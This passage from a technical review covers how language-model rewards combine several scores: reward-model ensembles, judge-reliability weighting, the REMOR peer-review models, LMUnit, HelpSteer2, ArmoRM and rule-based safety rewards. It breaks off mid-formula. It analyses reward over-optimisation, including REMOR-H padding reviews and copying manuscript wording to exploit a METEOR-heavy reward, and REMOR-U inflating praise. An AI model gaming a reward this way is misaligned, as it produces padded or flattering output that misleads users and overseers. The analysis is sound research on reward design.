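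Both rules are equivalent to weighted averages whose weights change with each response. The minimum puts all the weight on the member with the lowest score. The variance penalty gives member i a weight of (1 − λ(R_i − R̄))/k, where R_i is its score and R̄ is the mean score, so members that score a response above the mean get less than an equal share. For response B, these weights are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. Neither rule estimates its weights from votes, so both avoid estimation error, but they also give less weight to a member that is alone in scoring a good response highly.

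Neither rule helps with errors that all members share, which Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) examined. If every reward model in the ensemble has learned from the same votes that longer answers are better, all the scores for a padded answer will be too high, including the minimum. The variance may be close to zero even though the scores are wrong.

Later work still uses these rules. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) combines its reward models by the minimum and by the variance-penalised mean. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The implicit reward depends on how much more likely the trained policy is than the original model to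 write a response.

Taking a minimum requires the members' rewards to share a zero point. Preference votes do not provide one, because they determine only differences between rewards. If one member's scores were all two points lower than the others', the minimum would always be that member's score, and the other members would have no effect. The 2026 method therefore centres each member's rewards using responses to the same prompt that were not in that member's training data.

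Ensembles also take more memory and computation than a single reward model. For this reason, the 2024 paper on lightweight uncertainty estimation looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from one trained reward model.

### Weighting judges by reliability

Judges can differ far more in accuracy than the members of an ensemble do, which gives fitted weights more to gain. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, asked language models to compare responses from other models. They extended the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a reliability γ_k:

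P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)),

where s_i is the quality score of model i. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets every γ_k to 1. Xu and colleagues estimate the scores and reliabilities together, without human labels. A judge whose votes fit the estimated ranking gets a high γ_k, and during fitting each vote pulls on the scores in proportion to its judge's γ_k.

In one pool of eight judges, the estimates of reliability ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. If one model's score is 0.5 higher than another's, the most reliable judge prefers the better model 85% of the time, and the least reliable does so 51% of the time. Equal votes would give these two judges the same influence, even though the second is practically guessing.

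Xu and colleagues used 18 judges to compare 45 models. The 95% confidence intervals for the models' scores averaged 0.185 wide with reliability weights and 0.211 with equal votes. They report a 13.5% reduction, although these rounded widths give about 12%. They left out one judge with a reliability near zero because it made the calculation unstable.

Narrower intervals indicate greater precision only if the spread of the scores stays about the same. On another data set, from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, the average width fell from 0.278 to 0.264, but the range of the scores shrank from 1.93 to 1.31. Relative to that range, the intervals became about 40% wider. The reduction from 0.211 to 0.185 is therefore weak evidence of greater precision unless the spread of the 45 models' scores changed little.

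Agreement with human votes is a better test. For 20 models on Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 with reliability weights and 0.9699 with equal votes. The squared differences in rank add up to 6 for the weighted ranking, which three swaps of neighbouring models would produce, and 40 for the unweighted one. This is a single comparison, but the fitting did not use the human votes.

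Xu and colleagues also chose a pool of two strong judges and six weaker ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, they produced the reference ranking by fitting their weighted model to all the data, which gives the weighted method an advantage.

In the simulations, the 95% intervals from equal votes contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased scores. The intervals from the weighted model contained them about 95% of the time. Both results assume that the weighted model describes judges correctly, including that their errors are independent.

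The independence of language-model judges is doubtful because they often learn from similar text. If 12 of 18 judges favour long answers, the estimated ranking will favour them too, and the six judges without this bias will look unreliable. Fitted weights could then make the ranking worse than equal votes would. Moonshot AI developed both of the judges with the highest reliabilities in the pool of eight. Xu and colleagues had identified them as strong judges beforehand, but part of their apparent reliability could come from agreeing with each other.

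## Nine reward weights fitted from 130 votes on peer reviews

*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) trained two language models to write peer reviews of scientific papers and scored both on the same nine terms. REMOR-U was trained with equal weights on the terms in its reward, and REMOR-H with weights fitted to people's votes.

Eight of the terms are criticism, examples, importance and relevance, materials and methods, praise, presentation and reporting, results and discussion, and suggestions and solutions. A classifier labels each sentence with the terms it covers, and a review's score on a term is roughly the share of its sentences with that label. A sentence can have several labels, so "The paper is well written but section 3 needs an example" could count as praise, presentation, criticism and suggestion. None of the terms measures whether a criticism is correct.

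The ninth term is METEOR, a machine translation measure that Taechoyotin and Acuna use for relevance. It compares the words of the review with those of the manuscript. If P is the share of the review's words that match words in the manuscript, and R is the share of the manuscript's words that the review matches, METEOR is 10PR/(R + 9P), reduced by up to half when the matching words are scattered. Because a review is much shorter than the manuscript, METEOR scores are tiny, and writing more is an easy way to raise them. For example, if the manuscript has 8,000 words and every word of a 500-word review matches, P is 1, R is 0.0625, and the score is at most 0.07. A 1,000-word review could reach 0.14.

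Both models began as a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Taechoyotin and Acuna first trained it to imitate about 1,700 reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They chose reviews whose equal-weight rewards were in the top tenth. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model wrote four reviews of each manuscript, and training made it more likely to write the ones with higher rewards.

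### From votes to weights

The votes came from an earlier study, *MAMORX*, in which Taechoyotin, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare reviews by human reviewers and several AI systems, including their own, MAMORX. According to the study's poster, 13 graduate students made 140 judgments on reviews of 30 papers, 20 of which had a human review. Each vote recorded which of two reviews was better overall, or that they were equal. The fit for REMOR-H used 130 of these votes.

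Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted the weights in six ways. Two were Bradley–Terry regressions, and two were linear regressions that allowed for ties and ruled out negative weights. The other two treated each vote as a constraint, so that the winner had to score higher than the loser and tied reviews had to score the same. The published formula for the last two methods requires weights of at least zero that add up to no more than 1. The published weights include −0.24 and add up to 4.02 without the penalty on their size, so the actual calculation must have differed from the formula.

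For each method, they then subtracted the smallest weight from all nine, rescaled the results to add up to nine, and added 0.01 to each so that no term would have zero weight in training.

| Method | Criticism, as fitted | Criticism, final | METEOR, as fitted | METEOR, final | F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | −0.20 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 2.34 | 0.33 |
| Bradley–Terry, cross-validated | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 3.96 | 0.41 |
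| Linear regression with ties | 0.00 | 0.01 | 19.09 | 8.67 | 0.57 |
| Linear regression with ties, scaled | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 7.42 | 0.47 |
| Constraints | 0.79 | 1.50 | 2.27 | 3.63 | 0.46 |
| Constraints with a penalty on size | 0.49 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 3.70 | 0.44 |

F1 measures predictive accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and missed cases lower it. Taechoyotin and Acuna calculated it by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the votes at a time, and chose the method with the highest F1, 0.57. That method's final weights are 8.67 for METEOR, 0.16 for suggestions, 0.11 for importance and 0.01 for each of the other six terms.

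An F1 of 0.57 is better than guessing, which would score about 0.33 if wins for either side and ties were equally common. But a proportion measured on 130 votes has a standard error of about 0.04, and the best of six noisy scores tends to be too high. Adding 0.01 to each weight barely changed the reward, yet it raised this method's F1 from 0.55 to 0.57.

F1 also depends on the overall size of the weights. The scaled regression had an F1 of 0.08 before the adjustment, which multiplied its weights by about 16 and left their ratios almost unchanged. Nearly every pair of reviews therefore kept the same order, but F1 rose to 0.47, probably because larger weights left fewer pairs of scores close enough to count as ties. Some of the differences in the table may reflect how often each method predicted a tie.

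The plain Bradley–Terry fit gave negative weights to five terms, including −0.74 for examples. Taechoyotin and Acuna thought negative weights made no sense here, so they added 0.74 to every weight, which mixes the fitted reward with an equally weighted one. This made the weight for criticism positive but lowered F1 from 0.43 to 0.33.

These Bradley–Terry weights were also too small to predict much. METEOR's weight was 1.21, and a difference of 0.03 is large for this term. If the other scores are equal, a review that scores 0.03 higher on METEOR has a 50.9% chance of winning. Common software penalizes large weights in logistic regression by default, which could have kept METEOR's weight this low.

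### METEOR's share of each reward

Taechoyotin and Acuna report mean scores for reviews of about 5,500 ICLR papers. The second column gives the model's scores after it learned to imitate good reviews but before reinforcement learning.

| Term | Human reviews | Imitation only | REMOR-U | REMOR-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.310 | 0.169 |
| Examples | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.041 |
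| Importance and relevance | 0.118 | 0.277 | 0.564 | 0.380 |
| Materials and methods | 0.558 | 0.776 | 0.794 | 0.780 |
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.605 | 0.333 |
| Presentation and reporting | 0.189 | 0.164 | 0.322 | 0.144 |
| Results and discussion | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.594 | 0.327 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.548 | 0.378 |
| METEOR | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| **Equal-weight reward** | 1.654 | 2.349 | 3.884 | 2.614 |
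| **Fitted reward** | 0.285 | 0.276 | 0.470 | 0.670 |

METEOR contributes 8.67 × 0.063 = 0.55 to REMOR-H's mean fitted reward of 0.67, or about four fifths. With equal weights, it contributes 0.026 to the human reviews' mean reward of 1.654, which is 1.6%.

Neither reward balanced the nine terms. METEOR's scores are near 0.03, while those for materials and methods reach 0.8, so METEOR had almost no effect when the raw scores were weighted equally. The fitted weights instead made almost all the other terms irrelevant. In human reviews, the other eight terms average 0.20, so METEOR would need nearly eight times their weight to contribute as much as one of them does on average.

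Shares of a mean can mislead because training responds to differences between reviews, but the changes in reward during reinforcement learning show the same pattern. REMOR-H's fitted reward rose by 0.394, and METEOR accounts for 0.355 of that, or 90%. REMOR-U's equal-weight reward rose by 1.535, of which METEOR accounts for less than 1%.

The choice among the six methods greatly changes how much some terms contribute to the reward. Multiplying the human reviews' mean scores by each set of final weights gives METEOR between 4% and 81% of the reward. Criticism contributes 29% under the constraint method without a penalty and less than 1% under the method that Taechoyotin and Acuna chose.

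### The two trained models

REMOR-H repeated far more of the manuscripts' wording. Its METEOR score was 2.4 times that of the human reviews on the ICLR papers and about five times on a second set of papers from two other conferences. Its criticism score fell by about a quarter during reinforcement learning. Taechoyotin and Acuna found its reviews too long, redundant and hard to follow as a whole, and they attributed this to the METEOR weight. They judged REMOR-U the better model and described its comments as direct and concise.

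The average rewards can't confirm this verdict, because each model scores higher than the other on the reward it was trained to maximise. REMOR-U leads by 3.884 to 2.614 on the equal-weight reward, and REMOR-H leads by 0.670 to 0.470 on the fitted one. Each model also scores about 2.35 times as high as the human reviews on the reward it was trained on, but the human reviewers weren't trying to maximise either reward.

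The researchers therefore base their judgment that REMOR-U writes better reviews on their own reading. They acknowledge that experts should check it by comparing reviews without knowing which model wrote each one. Their complaint about REMOR-H is plausible, since METEOR rewards length and copying. The case that REMOR-U writes good reviews is weaker. The eight sentence-level scores add up to 1.63 in the human reviews, so an average sentence deals with between one and two aspects. They add up to 3.85 in REMOR-U's reviews. Such dense sentences could come from a careful reviewer or from a model that has learned to mention as many aspects as possible.

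Taechoyotin and Acuna wanted to correct AI reviewers' tendency to praise too much. Equal weights reward praise as much as criticism, and praise rose more than any other term during REMOR-U's training. About 60% of REMOR-U's sentences contain praise and 31% contain criticism, compared with 13% and 21% in human reviews.

The experiment is also a poor test of equal weighting in general, because REMOR-U in effect learned from eight terms and REMOR-H from little more than METEOR. Nobody trained a third model on equally weighted, standardised terms, which would have given METEOR a real but limited influence.

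### Do equal weights predict the votes?

Taechoyotin and Acuna don't report an F1 for equal weights, but their results for papers from ACL 2017 and NeurIPS 2019 give indirect evidence. The contest also used papers from these two conferences. In MAMORX and MARG-S, several AI agents work on a review together. The last two rows show simpler AI systems.

| Reviewer | METEOR | Equal-weight reward | Fitted reward |
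|---|---|---|---|
| MAMORX | 0.067 | 1.658 | 0.658 |
| MARG-S | 0.050 | 1.615 | 0.514 |
| Human | 0.029 | 1.762 | 0.306 |
| Barebones prompt | 0.022 | 1.700 | 0.269 |
| Structured prompt | 0.009 | 0.978 | 0.128 |

In the contest, voters preferred MAMORX to the human reviews by a wide margin, and Taechoyotin and colleagues report that another multi-agent system came second among the AI systems. The fitted reward also ranks the two multi-agent systems highest, while the equal-weight reward ranks the human reviews first and places even the barebones prompt above MAMORX. Equal weights on the raw scores would probably have predicted these votes worse than the fitted weights did, although averages can't show how individual votes would go and the fitted weights were derived from these same votes. Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred the model trained on the equal-weight reward.

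### A small sample, unmatched scales or the voters' taste

The 130 votes provide about 14 votes for each of the nine weights, while Go and colleagues needed about 36 per weight for a stable fit. The votes also aren't fully independent, because each student cast about ten of them. If votes by the same student have a correlation of just 0.1, the 130 votes provide only as much information as about 70 independent votes. The votes also share 30 papers, which reduces that number further. Taechoyotin and Acuna list the small number of votes among their study's limitations.

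Even a large sample would leave many votes unpredictable. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) found that people who evaluated the same reviews at NeurIPS 2022 disagreed 28% to 32% of the time. If two voters disagree that often about which of two reviews is better, no set of weights can predict more than about 82% of the votes.

The small sample can explain why the weights on most terms are so unstable. Criticism gets a negative weight from both Bradley–Terry fits, zero from both linear regressions and a positive weight from both constraint methods. All six methods give METEOR the largest weight. Its lead may still be partly luck, since the methods share one sample, but these voters did tend to choose reviews with higher METEOR scores.

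That doesn't necessarily mean the voters valued relevance. METEOR scores differ so much between the systems in the contest that they may simply indicate who wrote the review. MAMORX also examined the figures and searched for related work, and voters may have liked its reviews for those reasons. A regression with no term for figures or originality would attribute that preference to METEOR. More votes on the same systems would make METEOR's weight more precise but wouldn't fix this problem. New votes on long and short reviews from a single system would be more informative.

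Voters may also have liked length itself. Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews averaging 268 words and padded them to an average of 755 without adding anything useful. They did this by repeating headings and summaries and, in some cases, copying in the paper's abstract, which would also raise METEOR. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to evaluate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale and were also rated more constructive and better supported. These evaluators were not the 13 students, but the trial shows that experienced reviewers reward padding. A model trained on such votes could learn to write long, redundant reviews like those REMOR-H produced.

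Differences in scale explain part of METEOR's weight. METEOR's scores vary little, so its weight of 8.67 out of 9 looks more extreme than it is. The scaled regression may correct for this, though Taechoyotin and Acuna don't explain the scaling. If it means standardising the terms, METEOR's weight is 0.47, compared with 0.06 for suggestions and 0.03 for importance. Dividing 0.47 by the unscaled weight of 19.09 gives METEOR a standard deviation of about 0.025, which fits the range of scores in the contest systems. METEOR would still have 84% of the total weight after standardising, so scale doesn't account for its dominance in the fit. Scale mattered more for REMOR-U, where it nearly removed METEOR from the reward.

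Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that people don't value criticism in a review, although reviewer guidelines encourage it, because they perceive it as negative. Goldberg and colleagues provide some support for this. In their study, authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their papers 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, and the gap remained after controlling for review quality. But authors' reactions to reviews of their own papers are a poor guide to how students judge reviews of other people's papers.

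The fitted weights are weak evidence that voters disliked criticism. The regression behind REMOR-H gave criticism a weight of zero, but it gave the same weight to praise, examples and three other terms. Voters who disliked criticism would presumably have liked praise, yet the plain Bradley–Terry fit gave praise a negative weight. Because the regression ruled out negative weights, the zero for criticism is consistent with anything from indifference to strong dislike. Even if a larger sample confirmed the dislike, the developers would have to decide whether an AI reviewer's reward should reflect it.

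### Equal weights in the follow-up

*REMOR* calls its fitted reward "human-aligned", though the researchers had doubts about that label. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) still says that optimising this reward produced reviews that fit human preferences better. No human comparison in *REMOR* supports this, and the researchers preferred the model trained without the fitted weights.

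In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) returned to the problem with a new 8-billion-parameter model. They kept the nine terms and added three rewards for agreeing with a description of the reviewed paper's figures, agreeing with an assessment of its novelty, and setting out reasoning before the review. They gave every term the same weight, acknowledged that equal weights "may be suboptimal", and left other weightings to future work.

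The new system had the highest total on the nine original terms among the systems compared, including REMOR. These scores are automatic, so the result doesn't establish whether people would prefer its reviews. METEOR's scores were still barely a tenth of the other terms', so it again had little influence.

Criticism was the only term whose score fell during training, while several others rose, including praise, importance, and results and discussion. With equal weights, a review that loses 0.10 on criticism and gains 0.05 on each of those three terms gets a reward 0.05 higher. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest grouping the terms in future work. If the three terms shared a single weight, the same change would lower the reward by 0.05.

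## Attribute weights fitted from large preference sets

REMOR had about 14 votes for each weight. A developer who scores every response on the same few terms can collect far more per weight, because a vote on any prompt helps to estimate all the weights. *LMUNIT* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) compared equal and fitted weights in this setting, with eight terms and up to 187 votes per weight.

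LMUnit is a language model that scores a response on any written question. It assigns a probability to each value from 0 to 6, and the score is their probability-weighted average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked the same eight questions about every response: whether it is helpful, relevant, accurate, clear, thorough, succinct, engaging and ethical.

They then looked for the weights between 0 and 1 that most often gave the higher total to the response people preferred. They used Bayesian optimisation because small steps don't work well here, as moving a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves every pair in the same order. After each trial, this method re-estimates how accurate untried weights would be, then tries those most likely to beat the best result so far. The search started from equal weights and ran for 200 trials. No weight could fall below 0, so the search couldn't give a term the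 wrong sign, an error that probably hurt regression on the 20 data sets of Czerlinski and colleagues.

The votes came from two benchmarks, RewardBench and LFQA. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, divided into four sections (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning). Its overall score is the average accuracy over the sections. LFQA consists of long answers that experts compared in pairs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used half of the pairs in each benchmark to fit one set of weights for LFQA and a separate set for each section of RewardBench.

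| Reward | RewardBench | LFQA |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 91.56% | 76.15% |
| Eight questions, equal weights | 90.54% | 74.62% |
| Eight questions, fitted weights | 93.45% | 76.53% |

Equal weights came last on both benchmarks, behind even a single question. Fitted weights beat both on RewardBench, but their advantage on LFQA is much weaker. The LFQA percentages correspond to 260 pairs, so fitted weights got five more pairs right than equal weights and one more than the single question. Even if fitting had changed only five of the equal-weight choices and corrected them all, the p-value would be 0.06. The LFQA fit used about 130 pairs, or 16 per weight, which is hardly more than REMOR had.

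### The held-out half of RewardBench

The scores in the table cover benchmarks that also supplied the votes for fitting. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare this to tuning on the test set, and they also report results for the half of RewardBench that they kept out of the fitting:

| Reward | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness question alone | 96.1 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
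| Equal weights | 97.2 | 79.9 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| One fitted set | 95.6 | 84.3 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 92.2 |
| One fitted set per section | 97.8 | 86.5 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 93.4 |

The single set of eight weights was fitted to about 1,490 pairs, or 187 per weight. Separate sets for the four sections make 32 weights, with an average of 47 pairs each. Go and colleagues needed about 36 votes per weight for a stable fit, so neither fit should have a large estimation error. The section weights scored almost the same on the held-out half as in the first table, as expected without overfitting, but it is unclear how much the pairs behind the two scores overlap.

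Each average in the table has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between two rewards is usually less noisy when both are tested on the same pairs than when their scores are independent. The section weights' 2.4-point lead over equal weights is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the single fitted set's 0.6-point lead over the helpfulness question could easily be.

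Two thirds of the gain from section weights came from harder chat, where equal weights scored 79.9% and the helpfulness question alone scored 86.0%. The other seven questions evidently outweighed the most useful one, perhaps because the worse responses in this section are often clear and engaging. In ordinary chat, equal weights were right on 97.2% of pairs, and section weights corrected only one more pair of about 179.

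Fitting also helped two weaker judges from the Prometheus 2 family. It raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.49% to 89.06% for one and from 76.38% to 79.79% for the other. These accuracies again include the pairs that supplied the votes, but with this many pairs, overfitting can't explain a gain of more than eight points. A weaker judge may answer some of the eight questions badly, and equal weights count those answers as much as the good ones.

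Section weights are harder to use in deployment, because the reward model must first identify which section each prompt belongs to. They also reflect both how much each term matters and what kind of task the prompt sets. Knowing the task can help even without fitting. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, Saad-Falcon and colleagues first used LMUnit to rate only whether each response was helpful, which gave a score of 75.2. They then chose one question to suit each section, such as whether the response was free of factual errors, and the score rose to 80.5. This amounts to assigning all the weight by hand to one term per section. They knew what each section tested, whereas a developer knows less precisely what real users' prompts will test.

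Held-out pairs from RewardBench test the weights on new responses but not on a new kind of data. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe the weights as a reflection of the preferences in one data set, "not intended to generalize to other settings".

### Choosing weights on the benchmark that reports the score

LMUnit's fitting procedure followed an earlier example from Nvidia, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three annotators rated each of about 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained reward models of two sizes to predict the five ratings, then searched for the weights that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench.

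| Term | Standard deviation of ratings | Weight, 70-billion-parameter model | Weight, 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | −0.40 | −0.33 |

(The paper prints the larger model's weight on helpfulness as "0, 3", presumably a slip for 0.3.)

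The two searches agree closely except on helpfulness, whose weight fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, which in a regression would multiply the variance of each weight by about nine. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the two models need different weights.

Equal weighting can go wrong if a term is given the wrong sign, as verbosity shows. Verbosity ratings, which are higher for wordier responses, have a slight positive correlation with helpfulness (0.06). A designer who took the sign from that correlation would reward wordy answers, but both searches penalise them once the other terms are in the sum.

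With these weights, the larger model scored 92.0% on RewardBench and led the public ranking in June 2024. Wang, Dong and colleagues don't report a score for equal weights. The next model in their comparison scored 90.8%, which is 1.2 points lower. Switching from equal to fitted weights added 2.9 points for LMUnit, so the choice of weights alone could decide which model ranks first.

Searching for weights on the test data exaggerates accuracy because the search keeps whichever weights happened to do best on those pairs. Suppose 20 sets of weights are equally accurate, any two of them disagree on 4% of pairs, and their errors are otherwise independent. Luck would put the best of the 20 about 0.5 percentage points above their average on 2,985 pairs, and about 2.3 points above it on 130 pairs. In a case like LFQA, where half of the 260 pairs are used for fitting and half are new, an excess of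 2.3 points on the fitting half adds three correct pairs, compared with LMUnit's total gain of five pairs there.

Because there were only five weights and nearly 3,000 pairs, luck probably added little to Nvidia's score. But the weights also adapt to how the benchmark was put together, and a larger benchmark wouldn't fix that. RewardBench gives each of its four sections a quarter of the score, so weights that suit harder chat gain a lot even if a developer's own users rarely send such prompts. Testing on a held-out half won't detect this because both halves have the same mixture, so the weights need to be tested on votes from another source.

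The closest thing to such a test is an optional part of RewardBench that draws on older preference data. The larger Nvidia model scored 67.4% there, while ArmoRM, which scored 90.8% on the main sections, scored 74.3%. Several of the competing models had trained on matching data, and the older votes contain many errors, so these scores don't show that Nvidia's weights transfer poorly to other data.

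Wang, Dong and colleagues also used the weights in training. They scored ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts by 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, picked the best and worst, and trained a policy to prefer the best. They trained another policy with the standardised sum as its reward. They had chosen the weights because these separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, and they didn't train a policy with equal weights for comparison.

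*HelpSteer2-Preference*, a later Nvidia study (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), compared a reward model trained on all five ratings with one trained on helpfulness alone, which needs no weights. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% for the five-rating model. The gap is small, and the models also differ in other aspects of their training. But as with LMUnit, an overall judgment was competitive with a sum. Annotators who rate helpfulness already weigh correctness and clarity for each prompt, which a fixed set of weights cannot do.

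### Weights that change with the prompt

ArmoRM computes a new set of weights for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who present the model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and much less when a user wants help with mathematics.

They started with an existing reward model of 8 billion parameters and kept its parameters fixed. They added a layer that predicts 19 ratings, which came from eight data sets and were rescaled to between 0 and 1. A small gating network then takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. They trained this network on more than 970,000 preference pairs from ten data sets, using the Bradley–Terry model to link rewards to votes.

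If the 19 weights were fixed, there would be about 50,000 votes per weight. The gating network instead has to learn a rule for turning any prompt into weights. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the connections between those layers alone have more than two million parameters, about twice the number of votes. Networks with more parameters than data points can still predict well, but votes per weight is no longer a useful guide to estimation error.

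Most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, and the gating network couldn't correct for that with a negative weight. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore adjusted each rating before weighting it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity.

The designers chose each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference data set. If λ for helpfulness is 0.5, for example, a response that scores 0.2 higher on verbosity loses 0.1 from its helpfulness rating. This gives verbosity a negative weight, as in Nvidia's search, but the designers set the weight to remove a correlation, without using the preference votes.

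ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, counting the benchmark's older preference data at half weight. A Bradley–Terry reward model on the same base, which also supplied ArmoRM's fixed parameters, scored 83.6, and GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 84.2. Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit both the ratings and the gating network for the improvement. Their comparison can't separate the two effects, because the Bradley–Terry model lacked both, as well as the verbosity adjustment. They report no results for a version with equal weights or with one fixed set of weights.

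Weighting each of the 19 adjusted ratings by 1/19 would provide the missing comparison without any new training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, already uses a similar average. For analyses that require a single direction for ArmoRM's reward, it takes the plain mean of the 19 directions that produce the ratings. The mean is a convenient approximation for studying the model, since the true direction changes with each prompt. Its use in the library is not evidence that equal weights would rank responses as well as the gating network does.

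### Rule-based rewards and hand-set weights

OpenAI researchers fitted weights without collecting any votes. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a policy to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They kept an existing reward for helpfulness and added a weighted sum of safety terms:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ φᵢ.

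Most of the terms φᵢ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The others are the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five overall classes, from ideal to disallowed. There are 20 terms for prompts that call for a firm refusal, 23 for those that call for a gentle one, and 18 for prompts that the policy should answer.

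For each of about 6,700 prompts, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses of known quality. A dangerous request might get one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a lecturing tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The ranking followed from their written policy. They then fitted the weights by minimising the hinge loss, which for a better response a and a worse response b is

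max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

If the ideal refusal has a total reward of 2.0 and a lecturing one has 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and fitting adjusts the weights to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair stops affecting the weights, whereas in a Bradley–Terry fit it would still have some effect.

Their main comparison was with a policy trained on human safety ratings. They measured safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts together as an F1 score, on which the rule-based policy reached 97.1 and the policy trained on human ratings 91.7. That result concerns the whole method, but an appendix compares the fitted weights with weights set by hand. The hand-set version used only the five classes, with 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable with faults of style, −1/3 for each of the next two and −1 for disallowed. Mu and colleagues also tried the same weights multiplied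 by ten. They trained a smaller policy with each version:

| Weights | F1 | Firm refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, times ten | 92.9 | 67.5% |

(The headings for safety and over-refusal seem to be swapped in some rows of the original table, but F1 treats the two alike.)

The F1 scores have standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9, so a lead of about one point could be noise. The difference in style is far too large to be noise, and most of it comes from the overall size of the weights. Size affects the ranking because the safety terms have to outweigh a helpfulness reward with a fixed weight. For example, if the helpfulness reward scores a lecturing refusal 2 points above an ideal one, the lecturing refusal wins under the hand-set weights, because the safety terms put the ideal refusal only 2/3 of a point ahead. Multiplying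 those weights by ten raises that lead to 6.7 points, and the ideal refusal wins. Equal weights would need the same adjustment, because making the safety terms equal to one another doesn't determine their size relative to the helpfulness reward.

Mu and colleagues also varied the amount of data and found that about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. With 20 terms, that is 15 prompts per weight, and each prompt provides several comparisons among its four responses. Fitting weights to human votes would probably take more prompts, because the researchers generated each response to fit a known place in the ranking, so their labels contained little noise. A mild penalty on large weights also made the fit more stable.

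*ENCORE* (2025) proposes using the entropy of safety rules' scores to guide the rules' weights. Entropy is highest when the scores are spread evenly over the possible values. The paper includes a proof that a Bradley–Terry fit gives little weight to high-entropy rules. The proof correctly shows that a rule's weight stays small if its score differences are unrelated to the votes, because the votes' effects on the weight cancel out. But it then treats high entropy as if it meant random guessing. A rule whose scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5 can still agree with every vote, so checking whether a rule predicts the votes requires comparing its scores with them.

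Mu and colleagues varied the sample size only for fitted weights, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared equal and fitted weights at one sample size per benchmark, so neither experiment shows how many votes are needed before fitted weights outperform equal ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues could find that number for LMUnit by refitting the eight weights on 50, 100, 200 and more of the RewardBench pairs. They could also test the RewardBench weights on a new kind of data by applying them to LFQA, without collecting new votes.

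## Weighting the criteria of a rubric written for one prompt

Developers often write a rubric for a single prompt, with criteria that, unlike accuracy and clarity, don't apply to other prompts. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might include "warns about kidney damage", and votes on other prompts give no direct information about how much that criterion should count. OpenAI's rule-based rewards avoided this problem because all prompts of one type shared the same terms.

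The votes on one prompt are usually too few to replace the missing information. PointRubric is a data set that records which criteria each response satisfies. Its training split has 417 prompts and 2,182 pairs in which one response satisfies more criteria than the other, or about five pairs per prompt. In the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, each example is a single pair with a preference label. If the preferred response does better on any criterion, putting all the weight on that criterion predicts the label perfectly, and the data can't show whether that weighting is wrong.

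Experts can assign the weights, but this is expensive when every prompt needs its own set. Developers therefore commonly average the criteria equally.

### Reward gain

Equal weights on a rubric's criteria don't give them equal influence if the judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan and colleagues asked a judge whether a response satisfies a criterion and scored its answer as

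D = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

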